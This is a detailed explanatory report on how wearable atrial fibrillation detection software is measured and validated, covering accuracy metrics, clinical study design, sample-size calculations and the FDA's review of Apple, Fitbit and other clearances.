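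Researchers often plot sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold, which gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and report the area under it. Butkuvienė and colleagues advise against using that area to measure performance because it includes thresholds that no one would use in practice. A product has one threshold at a time, so users experience only the sensitivity and specificity at that threshold. A company can still use the curve to explain how it chose the threshold, provided it fixes that choice before the final test.

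### What counts as an episode

For a claim of continuous monitoring, the number of episodes the software finds depends heavily on how long AF must last to count. Cardiologists commonly use a minimum of 30 seconds on an ECG. *Comparison Between the 24-hour Holter Test and 72-hour Single-Lead Electrocardiogram Monitoring* reports that applying this minimum cut the detection rate of intermittent AF by 9.1%. Studies of heart monitors implanted under the skin of the chest often use two minutes.

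Software scores better when a study counts only longer episodes, because most false detections are short. *Atrial fibrillation detection performance of an insertable cardiac monitor* (Birgersdotter-Green, Ojeda and colleagues, 2025) compared an implanted monitor from Abbott with ECG recordings of up to a week in 135 patients. Of the episodes the monitor reported, 79.9% were real when the minimum length was two minutes, 87.4% when it was ten minutes and 97.1% when it was an hour. A company could therefore raise its positive predictive value (PPV), the share of reported episodes that are real, by 17 points without changing its algorithm. That would be defensible if only longer episodes affected treatment, but the company would then have to limit its claim to those episodes.

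The study is also useful because the researchers scored the same recordings in several units:

| Unit | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 100% | 83.3% | 70.9% |
| Episode (two minutes or more) | 99.4% | Not reported | 79.9% |
| Time | 93.0% | 99.3% | 97.4% |

The device falsely detected AF in 16 of the 96 people without it, which is a poor result for screening. But these false detections took up so little time that the time-based PPV was 97.4%. *Accuracy of atrial fibrillation detection by an insertable cardiac monitor* reports a similar gap for a monitor from a different maker, with an episode PPV of 76.3% and a time-based PPV of 99.3%. The episode row has no specificity because nobody can say how many separate non-episodes a normal day contains. *Diagnostic value of implantable loop recorder in patients undergoing cryoballoon ablation* also points out this problem.

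Once a company has fixed the minimum episode length, it needs a rule for matching the software's episodes to the real ones. The American standard for ambulatory ECG analyzers counts any overlap as a correct detection of AF, and PhysioNet's *epicmp* program applies this rule. Software that flags one minute of a ten-hour episode therefore gets full credit for detecting it. The standard also calls for time-based statistics, which would show that the software missed nearly all of those ten hours.

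Butkuvienė and colleagues used a stricter rule that required detected and real episodes to overlap by 50%. Two of their detectors scored much lower under this rule than they did on single beats or 30-second segments. The researchers suspect that such low scores are why developers seldom publish episode results.

In one recording from their data, the detector reported 518 episodes of AF when there were only eight, a problem the other methods hide. The software had labeled about 98% of the AF beats and 98% of the other beats correctly. But only 3.3% of the beats were AF, so the 2% error rate among the rest was enough to produce hundreds of false episodes. Those percentages give a PPV of about 63% for a single beat.

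For an overall score on such unbalanced data, the researchers recommend the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which uses all four counts:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

Here TP, TN, FP and FN are the true positives, true negatives, false positives and false negatives. A perfect detector scores 1 and a random one scores 0. The MCC for the recording with 518 episodes is about 0.78, although 98% of its beats are labeled correctly. MCC is useful for comparing algorithms, but users and doctors can't tell from it how to read a notification, so a company still needs the separate measures for its claim.

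Newer research has only partly taken up these recommendations. *A New AFIB Detection Method with Deep Neural Networks* (2026) scores the duration of AF as well as individual beats, after smoothing out short runs of alternating labels. This smoothing could merge or remove many of the 518 false episodes, so a company that uses it should apply the same smoothing in its product. *FOUND-AF* (Taleshinosrati, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared nine large pretrained ECG models on four public datasets and still scored 10-second windows. AF made up between 12.8% and 52.6% of the windows, so any PPV from these datasets would be far higher than the same model could achieve among consumers.

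Measuring accuracy by episode also raises a statistical problem. The FDA's 2007 guidance assumes that each patient contributes one result, but a single patient may have dozens of episodes. Birgersdotter-Green and colleagues found a PPV of 79.9% (confidence interval 77.6% to 82.1%) when they pooled all episodes, but 69.1% (56.9% to 81.3%) when they averaged each patient's PPV. Pooling gave the most weight to the patients with the most episodes and made the result look more precise than it was. The problem is worse with tachograms, since one person can supply hundreds.

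### Unreadable data and the denominator

Every formula above divides by some total, and a company can change that total by leaving out data the software couldn't read. The review *Detection of Arrhythmias Using Smartwatches* describes a study of the Apple Watch's ECG app by Racine and colleagues, with 734 patients. When they left out the recordings that the app could not classify, sensitivity was 88% and specificity 98%. When they counted those recordings as errors, sensitivity fell to 69% and specificity to 81%.

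A study can reasonably either leave out recordings for which the app gives no answer or count them as errors. Leaving them out shows users how far to trust an answer the app gives, while counting them as errors shows doctors how often the app will give a correct answer. A company that publishes only the first figure should also publish the share of recordings without an answer, so that readers can work out the second. STARD, a checklist for reporting studies of diagnostic tests, has an item on indeterminate results for this reason.

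Pulse software has more room to improve its score this way because it discards poor signals before classifying the rest. In a study by Sološenko and colleagues, listed in a review by Ding and colleagues, a pulse-based detector had a sensitivity of 72.0% when it analyzed 89.2% of the data. Its sensitivity was 97.2% with a stricter signal-quality threshold. Signals are usually worst when people move, so a product with a strict filter can perform very well while analyzing mostly nighttime data.

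Developers also leave out whole categories of recordings. Butkuvienė and colleagues found that only seven of 14 neural-network detectors using the same public database had been tested on every recording in it. Taleshinosrati and colleagues dropped the recordings labeled "noisy" and "other rhythm" from one of their four datasets. This is reasonable for comparing models, but the "other rhythm" recordings are the ones likely to cause false notifications.

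Episodes that happen when the patient isn't wearing the device are easy to overlook. *Accuracy of the Apple watch for detection of AF* tested the watch on 30 people who already had implanted heart devices. Over six months, the implants recorded 70 AF episodes of an hour or more, and the watch notified its wearer of 21 of them. The paper reports a sensitivity of 60% because it counts only the 35 episodes that happened while the person was wearing the watch. Counting all 70, the sensitivity would be 30%. The 60% measures how well the software detects AF while the watch is worn, but a claim about monitoring is closer to the 30%, which also reflects how often people wear it.

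Aguilar and colleagues estimated how much AF a watch would miss even if it never misread a signal. They took continuous recordings from implanted monitors in 346 patients who had undergone ablation, a procedure that destroys small areas of heart tissue to stop AF, and checked them only at the times when a watch would have taken a reading. AF or a related rhythm had returned in 163 patients. With the watch on from 8 a.m. to 10 p.m., Apple's notification rule would have found 70.6% of them and Fitbit's 64.4%. The simulation slightly favors Apple, because the researchers required three irregular readings out of five follow-ups, while Apple's 2018 rule requires four. When they assumed that movement made three quarters of the readings unusable, the figures fell to about 52% and 50%. Most of the missed patients had very little AF, typically less than 0.01% of the time, so the percentages may overstate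 how much the missed cases matter.

### AF burden and limits of agreement

Atrial fibrillation (AF) burden is a percentage, so a company cannot score it as right or wrong. The company also has to state how it calculates the percentage, because some researchers count days instead of time. *Continuous smartwatch monitoring after atrial fibrillation ablation* defined burden as the share of monitored days with an AF recording. By that definition, two participants who had AF during a 24-hour ECG both had a burden of 100% for the day, although one spent 0.12% of the day in AF and the other spent all of it.

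To measure accuracy, the company subtracts the reference burden from the device's estimate for each person. The average of these differences shows whether the device reads too high or too low overall. The limits of agreement show how far off it may be for one person:

limits of agreement = average difference ± 1.96 × standard deviation of the differences

The standard deviation measures how widely the differences spread around their average. If the differences follow a bell curve, about 95% of them fall between the limits, which are 1.96 standard deviations above and below the average. Some companies, including Apple, round 1.96 up to 2.

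An invented example with five people:

| Person | Reference burden | Device estimate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 1% | +1 |
| B | 10% | 13% | +3 |
| C | 30% | 26% | −4 |
| D | 60% | 67% | +7 |
| E | 100% | 98% | −2 |

The differences add up to 5, so the average is 1 point. Their distances from that average are 0, 2, −5, 6 and −3, whose squares add up to 74. Dividing by 4 (one less than the number of people) and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 4.3. The limits are 1 ± 8.4, or −7.4 to +9.4 points. An estimate of 20% from this device could mean a true burden of about 11% or about 27%.

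Suppose the company adds 15 people who have either no AF or constant AF, and the device gets each of them exactly right. The average difference falls to 0.25 and the standard deviation to 2.0, so the limits narrow to −3.7 and +4.2. They are now less than half as wide, even though the device is no better for people like B, C and D.

The share of time a person spends in atrial fibrillation (AF) is easier to estimate if they are always or never in AF, because the timing of the readings doesn't matter. For someone who is in AF half the time, the estimate depends on how many readings happen to fall within episodes. Permanent AF and weeks without any AF are both common among people with a diagnosis, so a study that doesn't deliberately recruit people between these extremes will have few of them.

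Apple's AFib History study included few people with a mid-range AF burden, the share of time a person spends in AF. The FDA broke down the results by burden in its *Medical Device Development Tool (MDDT) Summary of Evidence and Basis of Qualification*, when it later accepted the feature as a measuring tool for trials of ablation devices. Of 279 people, 175 had no AF during the week, 26 had some AF but a burden of no more than 33%, six were between 33% and 95%, and 72 were above 95%. Across the whole study, the limits of agreement were −11.4 and +12.8 percentage points. Six people are too few to show whether those limits hold for someone who is in AF about half the time.

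The errors varied more among people with no AF, however. Their standard deviation, calculated from the FDA's confidence intervals, was about 5.6 points, compared with about 2.9 among people with a burden of up to 33%. Since the average error among people with no AF was only 1.5 points, the software must have given a few of them a much larger false burden. Persistent irregular rhythms other than AF, which also cause false notifications, would explain this.

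A single person can also widen the limits considerably. Apple's main result covers 280 people, with an average difference of 0.67 points. The FDA's breakdown covers 279, with an average difference of 0.88 points. The missing person's estimate must therefore have been between 55 and 60 points too low. Without that person, the limits would have been about −9 and +11. The FDA does not explain why the breakdown leaves this person out.

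Average error and correlation are both easier to satisfy than limits of agreement, and companies and researchers often quote them. *Wearable Devices for Quantifying Atrial Fibrillation Burden*, a combined analysis of six studies with 448 patients, reports a mean error of 1%, with a range of −4% to 7%. That range describes the uncertainty in the average, and the error for one patient can be much larger. Correlation measures only whether high estimates go with high true values, so a device that always reported half the true burden would have a correlation of 1. A high correlation is also easy to achieve when most people are near zero and a few are far above. When Aguilar and colleagues simulated wearing a watch for one hour a day, Apple's and Fitbit's notification rules missed more than half of the patients whose atrial fibrillation had returned, but the correlation with the true burden was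 still 0.94 or higher.

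## Designing the clinical study

After choosing a measure, a company must design a study that can produce it by deciding how to establish each participant's true rhythm, whom to enroll, where people will wear the device, how good the result must be and how many participants that requires. FDA regulations specify only a few of these points. The agency offers guidance on the rest, but a company may take another approach if it meets the regulations.

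### What the FDA requires and what it recommends

The special controls for pulse-based software require clinical testing "under anticipated conditions of use". 21 CFR 860.7 limits the FDA to "valid scientific evidence" when it decides whether a device is safe and effective, which excludes isolated case reports and unsupported opinions. 21 CFR Part 812 requires a company to get the FDA's permission for a study that poses a significant risk to participants. Other studies generally need only an ethics board's approval. Apple classed its 2018 study as one of these lower-risk studies.

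By law, the FDA cannot refuse permission to start a study on the grounds that it may fail to support clearance. Permission therefore does not mean that the agency considers the design adequate, and a company that wants an opinion on its protocol has to ask for one. When a device differs technologically from its predicate, the law also allows the FDA to request only the information it needs to decide whether the two are equivalent.

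Four FDA guidance documents offer advice on study design, and none is binding. The 2007 statistical guidance covers tests with two possible results, such as AF or no AF, so it does not cover burden estimates. *Design Considerations for Pivotal Clinical Investigations for Medical Devices* (2013) gives advice on bias, performance goals and missing data. *Use of Real-World Evidence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Medical Devices* (December 2025) replaced a 2017 version. The most detailed advice on skin tone is in *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), which concerns devices that estimate blood oxygen through the skin. It was still a draft in April 2026, and it does not apply to heart-rhythm software.

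### Choosing the reference ECG

The reference ECG has to cover the same period as the device's readings. A 12-lead hospital ECG gives the most detailed picture of the heart, but it usually lasts ten seconds, while a notification depends on readings spread over an hour or more. A single-lead adhesive patch records for days as the wearer goes about normal life.

ECG readers may struggle to tell AF from atrial flutter, a related rhythm, on a patch recording. Apple counted both as AF in 2018 because doctors treat them the same way. That is reasonable for a notification, which sends the user to a doctor either way, but a company that claimed to distinguish the two would need ECG recordings with more leads.

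Wear time determines how much intermittent AF the study captures. Suppose a participant has an episode every ten days on average, at random times. A one-day patch has about a 10% chance of recording an episode, a seven-day patch about 50%, and a 14-day patch about 75%. If wear time is too short, most of the AF in the study will come from people who are always in AF, and the software will look more sensitive than it is.

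Apple asked participants to wear the patch for up to seven days and accepted as little as one hour of usable recording. The watch normally attempted a tachogram every two to four hours, so a one-hour recording might not overlap with a tachogram.

The company also has to match the clocks on the two devices. If the patch's clock gains ten seconds a day, it will be 70 seconds ahead after a week, and the ECG strip paired with a one-minute tachogram will show a different minute. This doesn't matter for someone in constant AF, but near the start or end of an episode the company would count correct readings as errors. If errors cluster around those moments, the company should line up the heartbeats in the two recordings to check the timing before attributing the errors to the algorithm.

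A delay between the notification and the ECG causes a similar problem. Apple mailed patches to people after they received a notification, and the AF might have stopped before the patch arrived. The FDA therefore advises companies to apply the device and the reference at nearly the same time. While participants wore the patch, Apple's app continued to generate notifications that they did not see, and Apple scored only the notifications and tachograms from that period.

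### Reading the ECG

In Apple's study, two readers independently labeled each strip as normal rhythm, AF, another irregular rhythm or unreadable. If they disagreed, a third reader decided. The readers did not know how the watch had classified the same minute. A reader who knew that the watch had flagged a doubtful strip might lean toward AF, which would make the watch look more accurate.

Extra readers matter because most strips show no AF, so even a low error rate produces many false cases. Suppose a study has 10,000 strips, 200 of them with AF, and the device classifies every one correctly. A single reader who mistakes 1% of the other strips for AF adds 98 false cases. The device appears to have found only 200 of 298 cases, for a sensitivity of 67%. If two readers and a tie-breaker each make independent errors at the same rate, only about three of those strips are mislabeled as AF, and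 the measured sensitivity is 98.5%. In practice the gain is smaller because the same difficult strips tend to confuse every reader.

If a company sends a new panel only the strips on which the device and the readers disagree, the device's results can only improve. If they disagree on 40 strips and the panel sides with the device on 15, the error count falls to 25, while any strips that both got wrong still count as correct. The FDA advises against revising results this way and says the panel would also have to check at least a sample of the strips on which both agreed.

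Before it sees the data, the company needs to decide how to handle unreadable strips from the reference patch. A device reading can't be checked without a readable strip, so studies usually exclude it, as Apple did. But patch signals tend to fail when people move, which is also when the watch struggles, so these exclusions probably remove difficult minutes. The company should report how many strips were unreadable and whether the device had flagged them.

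The study also needs a rule for how to count strips labeled "other irregular rhythm." For single tachograms, Apple planned to calculate specificity only for normal rhythm, so strips with other irregular rhythms would not lower it, even though those rhythms cause many false notifications. A company that uses this definition should also report specificity for all rhythms other than AF.

### Whom to enroll

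| Who gets the reference ECG | What the study measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Only people whom the software has notified | PPV | The missed cases stay hidden |
| People with known AF, plus controls without it | Sensitivity and specificity | The mix of participants is artificial |
| The general population | All of these at real prevalence | The study needs tens of thousands of people |

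In the earlier example of 100,000 wearers, 0.5% of whom have AF, the software notified 443 people with AF and 697 without it. If the company gives patches only to these 1,140 people, it can measure the PPV, but it learns nothing about the 57 people with AF who got no notification. If it calculated sensitivity from the patch wearers, it would get 100%, because everyone in that group was notified. The FDA calls this verification bias.

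In principle, the company could fix this by giving patches to a random sample of the people who were not notified and adjusting the calculation. But only about one in 1,700 of them has AF, so a sample of 10,000 would include about six missed cases, too few for a useful estimate. Enrolling only notified people therefore suits a claim like Fitbit's about how reliable notifications are, but it cannot support a claim about how much AF the software finds.

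Enrolling people with known atrial fibrillation (AF) solves the shortage of cases. Apple enrolled people with and without known AF in the study for its 2021 clearance. According to the 510k Database's *K212516 IRNF App* (2026), the study enrolled 573 people at four sites, and its primary outcome was sensitivity. A company using this design still has to calculate the positive predictive value (PPV) for ordinary users from an assumed prevalence.

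The result also depends on which patients the company recruits. Suppose the software finds 99% of people who are always in AF but 60% of those with short episodes. The measured sensitivity is 91% if 80% of the recruits with AF are always in it, but 72% if only 30% are. The FDA calls this spectrum bias. It can also come from the choice of controls, since young, healthy people rarely have the irregular rhythms that cause false notifications. The company can reduce the bias by setting quotas for intermittent AF and for controls with other arrhythmias. For a burden claim, it should set quotas by burden so that enough people fall between 0% and 100%.

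People with known AF are also outside the intended use of notification software. The FDA recommends that a company report their results separately and consult the agency before adding them to a study of a rare condition. One argument for including them is that an irregular pulse looks much the same to an optical sensor whether or not a doctor has diagnosed it. However, many diagnosed patients take drugs that slow the heart, and their AF may be more persistent. Their results are more convincing if the company can show that heart rates and episode lengths in the study resemble those of undiagnosed people.

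A study of the general population avoids these problems but requires a very large sample. To find 140 people with AF at a prevalence of 0.5%, the company would have to put patches on 28,000 people. If it enrolled older adults with no AF diagnosis, at a prevalence of 3%, it would need about 4,700. That is a reasonable compromise, but it leaves the software untested in younger users.

Under its 2025 guidance, the FDA accepts real-world data, which may be cheaper to collect than data from a new study, when they are relevant and reliable enough for the decision. These include wearable data that people generate routinely. *FDA loosens restrictions on using patient-level RWD in medical device submissions* (Eglovitch, 2025) reports that the agency no longer always requires identifiable data on each patient and will judge each application separately. Heart-rhythm software is hard to validate with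 such data because doctors mostly order the reference ECGs for people who have symptoms or an alert, so medical records contain the same verification bias as a study of notified users.

Whichever group the company chooses, the final test must exclude anyone whose data was used to train the algorithm. Software can learn the peculiarities of the people it was trained on, and it will then perform better on them than on other people.

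### At home or under supervision

In a clinic, staff can check the patch, tighten the watch strap and ask participants to sit still, so nearly everyone supplies usable data. The company can also study rare rhythms in patients who are already in the hospital. But the results show only how the device performs under staff supervision.

*A guide to consumer-grade wearables in cardiovascular clinical care and population health* (Jamieson, Chico and colleagues, 2025) reviews how conditions affect optical sensors. At rest, wearables typically measure heart rate to within about two beats a minute. In the researchers' own tests, about 7% of Garmin readings and 12% of Fitbit readings were outliers during peak exercise. Sweat and the pressure of the watch on the skin also affected accuracy.

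Software that reads the pulse only when the user is still avoids much of the error caused by movement but collects fewer readings. A supervised study can therefore get the accuracy roughly right and still greatly overstate how often the software gets a reading in daily use. Measuring that requires participants to wear the device at home for days. The special control on "anticipated conditions of use" also suggests testing a consumer product at home. The FDA adds that if the company will not train buyers, it should not specially train the study's staff to use the device.

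Home studies can be small. Verily, a health technology company, enrolled 117 people at five sites for one, according to the 510k Database's *K213357 Study Watch with Irregular Pulse Monitor (Home)* (2026). A company can also test its main claim at home and use supervised sessions for rhythms that a home study would rarely capture.

### Setting the performance goal

A performance goal is a threshold that the company sets before the study. The study meets the goal if the lower confidence bound of its result is above that threshold. Using the bound allows for chance differences in who enrolled. Companies commonly use a one-sided 97.5% bound, which is the lower end of an ordinary two-sided 95% confidence interval. With that bound, software whose true performance was exactly at the goal would have about a 2.5% chance of passing.

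Suppose the lower bound of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity must exceed 80%. Software that detects AF in 45 of 50 people who have it has a sensitivity of 90%, but it fails because its lower bound is 78.6% by Wilson's method, a standard formula. If it detects AF in 180 of 200, the sensitivity is the same, but it passes because the lower bound is 85.1%.

In 2018, Apple's goal was a positive predictive value above 70% for a single tachogram. Meeting a goal proves little if the goal is too low, and the FDA advises companies not to set such goals on their own. It has more trust in thresholds from a medical society, a standards organization or its own guidance, and its 2025 guidance allows companies to derive one from real-world data. Without such a threshold, a company can start from its predicate device's results and ask the FDA to agree to a goal before the study starts.

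The FDA does not decide clearance solely on whether software meets the performance goal. It also notes that comparing a device with a fixed number cannot show that it is as good as another device. A 510(k) applicant that relies on a performance goal must therefore explain why software that meets it would be as safe and effective as the predicate.

### Calculating the number of participants

Suppose a company sets a goal of 80% for sensitivity and expects a true value of 90%. It wants a 90% chance of passing if that expectation is right, which statisticians call 90% power. The usual formula for the number of people with AF is:

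n = [1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 1.28 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the goal and p₁ the expected value. The 1.96 corresponds to the 97.5% bound and the 1.28 to the 90% power. With p₀ = 0.8 and p₁ = 0.9:

n = [1.96 × 0.4 + 1.28 × 0.3]² ÷ 0.1² = 1.168² ÷ 0.01 ≈ 136.4

The company needs 137 people with atrial fibrillation (AF), and the software has to detect at least 119 of them (86.9%). The sample size depends heavily on how high a sensitivity the company assumes. If the true sensitivity is 87%, a study with the same power needs about 300 people with AF.

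For specificity, with a goal of 97% and an expected value of 99%, the formula gives 533 people without AF. If a quarter of participants supply no usable data, the company has to enroll 183 people with AF and 711 without, or 894 in total. With a 90% chance of meeting each goal, the chance of meeting both is only about 81%.

This calculation assumes one result per person, but one person can supply dozens of tachograms, which tend to be right or wrong together. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

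design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

In this formula, m is the number of readings per person and ρ measures how alike those readings are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Suppose the company wants to test the sensitivity of single tachograms against the same 80% goal, each person with AF supplies 20 readings, and ρ is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7. The company needs 137 × 6.7, or about 918 readings, which takes 46 people instead of the seven it would calculate without the correction.

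Collecting more readings from each person does little to reduce the number of people needed, which can't fall below 42 (137 × 0.3, rounded up). The company has to use a pilot study to estimate ρ, the correlation between readings from the same person, and an estimate that is too low can leave the study too small.

The same correction applies to the analysis of the results. Suppose the goal is a PPV of 70% and 750 of 1,000 irregular tachograms are correct. If the company treats the tachograms as independent, the lower bound is 72.3% and the study passes. But if 50 people contributed 20 tachograms each and ρ is 0.3, the corrected lower bound is 68.1% and the study fails.

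Apple's 2018 analysis plan, which the FDA has released with redactions, used an "unadjusted" confidence bound for its main result even though participants could supply many tachograms. A redacted passage may describe an adjusted analysis, because the plan's list of abbreviations includes generalized estimating equations, a method that accounts for correlation among readings from the same person. Apple avoided this problem for notifications by counting only one per person. Another solution is to recalculate the result many times, each time drawing participants at random and including all of each selected person's readings.

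### Planning for missing data

Studies lose data when participants forget to charge the watch, patches fall off or people drop out. Random losses do little harm, but the heart rhythms of people who feel ill or move a lot may be harder both to record and to classify.

Apple's main results from 2021, including the sensitivity of 88.6% (124 of 140 people with AF), cover only 432 of the 573 people enrolled. If the 141 missing people had AF at the same rate, they would add about 46 cases. If the software had missed all of those cases, sensitivity would have been 67%. That is almost certainly too pessimistic, but it shows how much the sensitivity estimate depends on why those people are missing. A company can calculate how badly the software would have to do on the missing people for the study to fail, and then argue that such a result is implausible.

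The FDA recommends preventing data loss where possible and stating in the protocol how any losses will be handled. Apple's 2018 protocol allowed the company and its statistician to remove outliers "after investigation". Without a definition of an outlier, a reviewer can't tell whether the company removed faulty data or unfavorable results. Apple also added a new set of participants for analysis in a plan dated July 2018, about a month after its data cutoff. The plan required Apple to decide some exclusions before the analysis, which protects the result only if nobody had looked at the data earlier. A company avoids this doubt by finalizing the whole plan before enrollment ends.

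### Planning the subgroups

The FDA recommends reporting results by clinical and demographic group. For heart-rhythm software, the relevant characteristics include age, sex, race, skin tone, body mass and the presence of other arrhythmias. Most studies enroll enough people to meet their overall goal but too few to assess the software in any one group.

Apple's 2018 study included seven Black participants out of 269. Even if the software had been right about all seven, counting one reading each, the confidence interval for its accuracy would extend down to about 65%. A study with so few people in one group can therefore report "no difference" between groups when it had almost no chance of detecting one. To have a 90% chance of detecting a drop in sensitivity from 90% in one group to 80% in another, the company would need about 266 people with AF in each group.

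Testing many patient groups makes it more likely that a study will find a difference that isn't real. With six independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one such finding is about 26% if no real differences exist. The company should name its groups in advance, set enrollment quotas for the most important ones and treat unplanned findings as leads for further study.

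The study should set a quota for skin tone because pulse software depends on light passing through the skin. Race is a poor substitute, since people of the same race can have very different skin tones. For pulse oximeters, the FDA proposes measuring skin tone with both the Monk Skin Tone scale, a chart of ten shades, and the individual typology angle, which is calculated from an instrument's measurement of skin color. MedTech Dive reports that the draft guidance calls for at least 150 participants, with at least a quarter in each of three skin-tone groups. According to Undark (2025), half of the dark group should have very dark skin, or about 19 people in the smallest study the draft allows. The 2013 version asked for ten people, at least two of them with dark skin.

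Heart-rhythm companies could borrow these methods, but they should expect a different kind of error. An oximeter calculates oxygen from how much light is absorbed, so pigment can shift the result. Rhythm software needs only the timing of the pulses. If dark skin weakens the signal, the software will probably discard more readings, and accuracy on the rest may look normal. Companies should therefore report both accuracy and the share of usable readings by skin tone.

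Companies have often ignored nonbinding advice of this kind. Sleep Review describes a study of pulse oximeter clearances that found only 25% of the summaries published since 2016 contained any term related to race, ethnicity or skin color.

For notification software, the enrollment quota for people with other arrhythmias may be the most useful one. People with frequent premature beats are easier to recruit than people with undiagnosed AF because cardiology clinics already have them as patients. If the company leaves out people with premature beats, specificity will look high in the study and fall once older customers start wearing the device.

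## What cleared products submitted and how the FDA judged it

Public documents include clinical results for several heart-rhythm products, but each company counted its results differently. This table lists the main result for each clearance and the unit the company counted.

| Product and year | People enrolled | People in the main result | One result is | Main result | Goal set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
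| Apple notifications, 2018 | 269 | 226 | One irregular tachogram | PPV 66.6% (lower bound 63.0%) | Missed |
| Apple notifications, second version, 2021 | 573 | 432 | One person | Sensitivity 88.6%, specificity 99.3% | Met: no worse than the first version |
| Fitbit notifications, 2022 | Not in the summary | 225 | One detection | PPV 98.2% (lower bound 96.4%) | Not in the summary |
| Apple AFib History, 2022 | 413 | 280 | One person's weekly AF burden | Average difference 0.67 points, limits −11.4 and +12.8 | Met: upper limit below 15 points |
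| Verily Study Watch at home, 2022 | 117 | Not in the summary | One 15-minute interval | Sensitivity 96.1%, specificity 98.1% | Met, but the summary omits the thresholds |
| Masimo Radius VSM, 2026 | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced | Sensitivity 97%, specificity 100% | Not announced |

The Masimo figures come from a news report, Verily's enrollment figure comes from the 510(k) Database, and the rest come from FDA documents. In each of the three Apple studies, the main result does not include between 16% and 32% of the people enrolled.

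The FDA explained its reasoning in detail only for the 2018 decision, because it writes its own summary when it grants a De Novo request. For a 510(k), the company writes the public summary and the FDA's letter gives little more than the conclusion, so readers have to infer the FDA's standards for the later products from what it accepted.

### Apple's 2018 study

Apple's 2018 evidence came from the Apple Heart Study, which people joined through an app without visiting a clinic. Participants had to report that they had no AF diagnosis and took no blood thinners. When the watch first notified someone, the app connected them with a telehealth provider. The provider directed anyone with a medical emergency to emergency services and ordered an ECG patch for other eligible participants.

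Apple submitted its request before the study ended. According to the file the FDA released, the company used data from participants who had enrolled by June 22, 2018, and whose patch recordings cardiologists had already reviewed. Apple dated its study report August 7, and the FDA received the request on August 9.

The file also describes Apple's planned analysis. Apple defined its sample size as the number of irregular tachograms rather than people, and the FDA redacted the calculation behind it. The main test was one-sided at the 2.5% level, with no interim analysis. The performance goal was a PPV above 70% for single tachograms. The FDA redacted this goal from its decision summary and most of the file, but it is still visible in one section of the protocol. Apple set no goal for notifications, its secondary measure.

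The 226 people in the main result wore the patch for 6.3 days on average. During that time their watches recorded 10,432 tachograms, about seven per person per day, and classified 2,634 as irregular. Innolitics gives the PPV as 66.6%, so about a third of the irregular readings were not AF. The estimate itself was below 70%, so a larger study with the same PPV would also have failed.

The lower confidence bound of 63.0% is lower than Apple's plan would produce. The plan called for a bound that treats every reading as independent. For 2,634 readings, that gives:

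66.6% − 1.96 × √(0.666 × 0.334 ÷ 2,634) = 64.8%

The main result is about as precise as one from 660 independent readings, which would give a bound of 63.0%. Apple may have had the cardiologists check only a sample of the irregular readings, or its final calculation may have allowed for the similarity of readings from the same person. The FDA redacted the passages that would probably show which explanation is right.

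Notifications had a higher PPV than single tachograms. Of the 57 people whom the watch notified while they wore the patch, 45 had AF at the time, a PPV of 78.9% (95% confidence interval 66.1% to 88.6%). Notifications would also have missed Apple's 70% goal if Apple had applied it to them, because the lower bound of the interval is below 70%.

After the study, Apple also counted how many of the 226 people had AF at any time while wearing the patch, and found 94 (41.6%). Only 45 of those 94 (48%) got a correct notification during the patch period. The decision summary does not include this second figure, which comes from combining Apple's count with the notification result. The watch had notified all 94 at least once before the patch arrived, so it could detect an irregular rhythm in these people. It probably missed many of them that week because their episodes were short and the watch took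 only about seven readings a day.

### Why the FDA granted the request anyway

The FDA acknowledged that the study had missed its main goal, but called the other results "supportive of the device's effectiveness to detect AF." Its first argument for the benefit was that a user who received a notification had roughly a two-in-five chance (41.6%) that a week of ECG monitoring would find AF. It thought the feature could identify people who were worth testing properly, though it did not consider the watch a diagnostic tool. It also saw a use for people under 65, whom doctors have not traditionally regarded as high-risk.

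A rough comparison supports this argument. If patches find AF in 41.6% of notified users, a doctor finds one person with AF for every 2.4 patches ordered. If 0.5% of adults have undiagnosed AF, a doctor who ordered patches for adults at random would need at least 200 to find one. This comparison overstates the benefit of the notification itself, because notified users are older and less healthy than average (in Apple's study, their mean age was 59 and nearly half had high blood pressure). But even among older adults with a 3% prevalence, the doctor would need about 33 patches.

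The FDA had identified four risks and concluded that the special controls could keep them acceptable. According to the labeling, only an ECG can confirm AF, and Apple had run usability tests to check whether people understood the messages.

The FDA's reasoning is weakest on missed cases. Apple gave patches only to people the watch had notified, so the FDA had no figure for how many cases the watch missed and relied on the warning in the indications for use. That warning limits what Apple can claim but does not prevent missed cases. The 41.6% also came from an analysis Apple had not planned, and companies can usually find some favorable result if they choose the analysis after seeing the data.

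The missed goal makes the case for granting the request look weaker than it is. Apple had set the goal for a measure based on single tachograms, whose results users never see. The notification PPV was closer to what users experience, and Apple had named it in the protocol before the analysis. The FDA also judges a De Novo request on probable benefits and risks, so it can grant one even if a study misses its goal. Still, the choice of main measure matters when a company plans a study, and Apple could have avoided some of the difficulty by choosing one that matched its claim.

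### Fitbit's study and the gap with Apple

Fitbit also started with its own users, inviting those in the United States to join a study and running its algorithm on their pulse data. Innolitics reports that people whose data showed signs of AF then had a telehealth visit. Those who still qualified wore an ECG patch with their Fitbit for seven days and nights, and medical professionals read the ECGs.

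The algorithm detected AF in 225 people while they were wearing the patch, with a PPV of 98.2%. If each person counted once, 221 detections were right and four were wrong. The summary omits how many people wore the patch and how many of them had AF. It lists 2,094 adverse events among 1,275 participants, mostly skin irritation, anxiety about the study or a new diagnosis, and none was related to the software.

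The two studies do not show that Fitbit's notifications are more reliable than Apple's, even though Fitbit's PPV was 98.2% and Apple's was 78.9%. PPV depends on the share of people tested who have the condition, and that share may have been very different in the two groups.

Apple's results show how large this effect can be. Of the 94 people with AF during the patch period, 48% got a correct notification. If all 12 incorrect notifications went to the 132 people without AF, 9% of that group got one. The table keeps those two rates fixed and changes only the share of patch wearers who have AF:

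| Patch wearers who have AF | PPV of Apple's notifications |
|---|---|
| 20% | 57% |
| 41.6% (Apple's study) | 79% |
| 60% | 89% |
| 80% | 95% |
| 91% | 98% |

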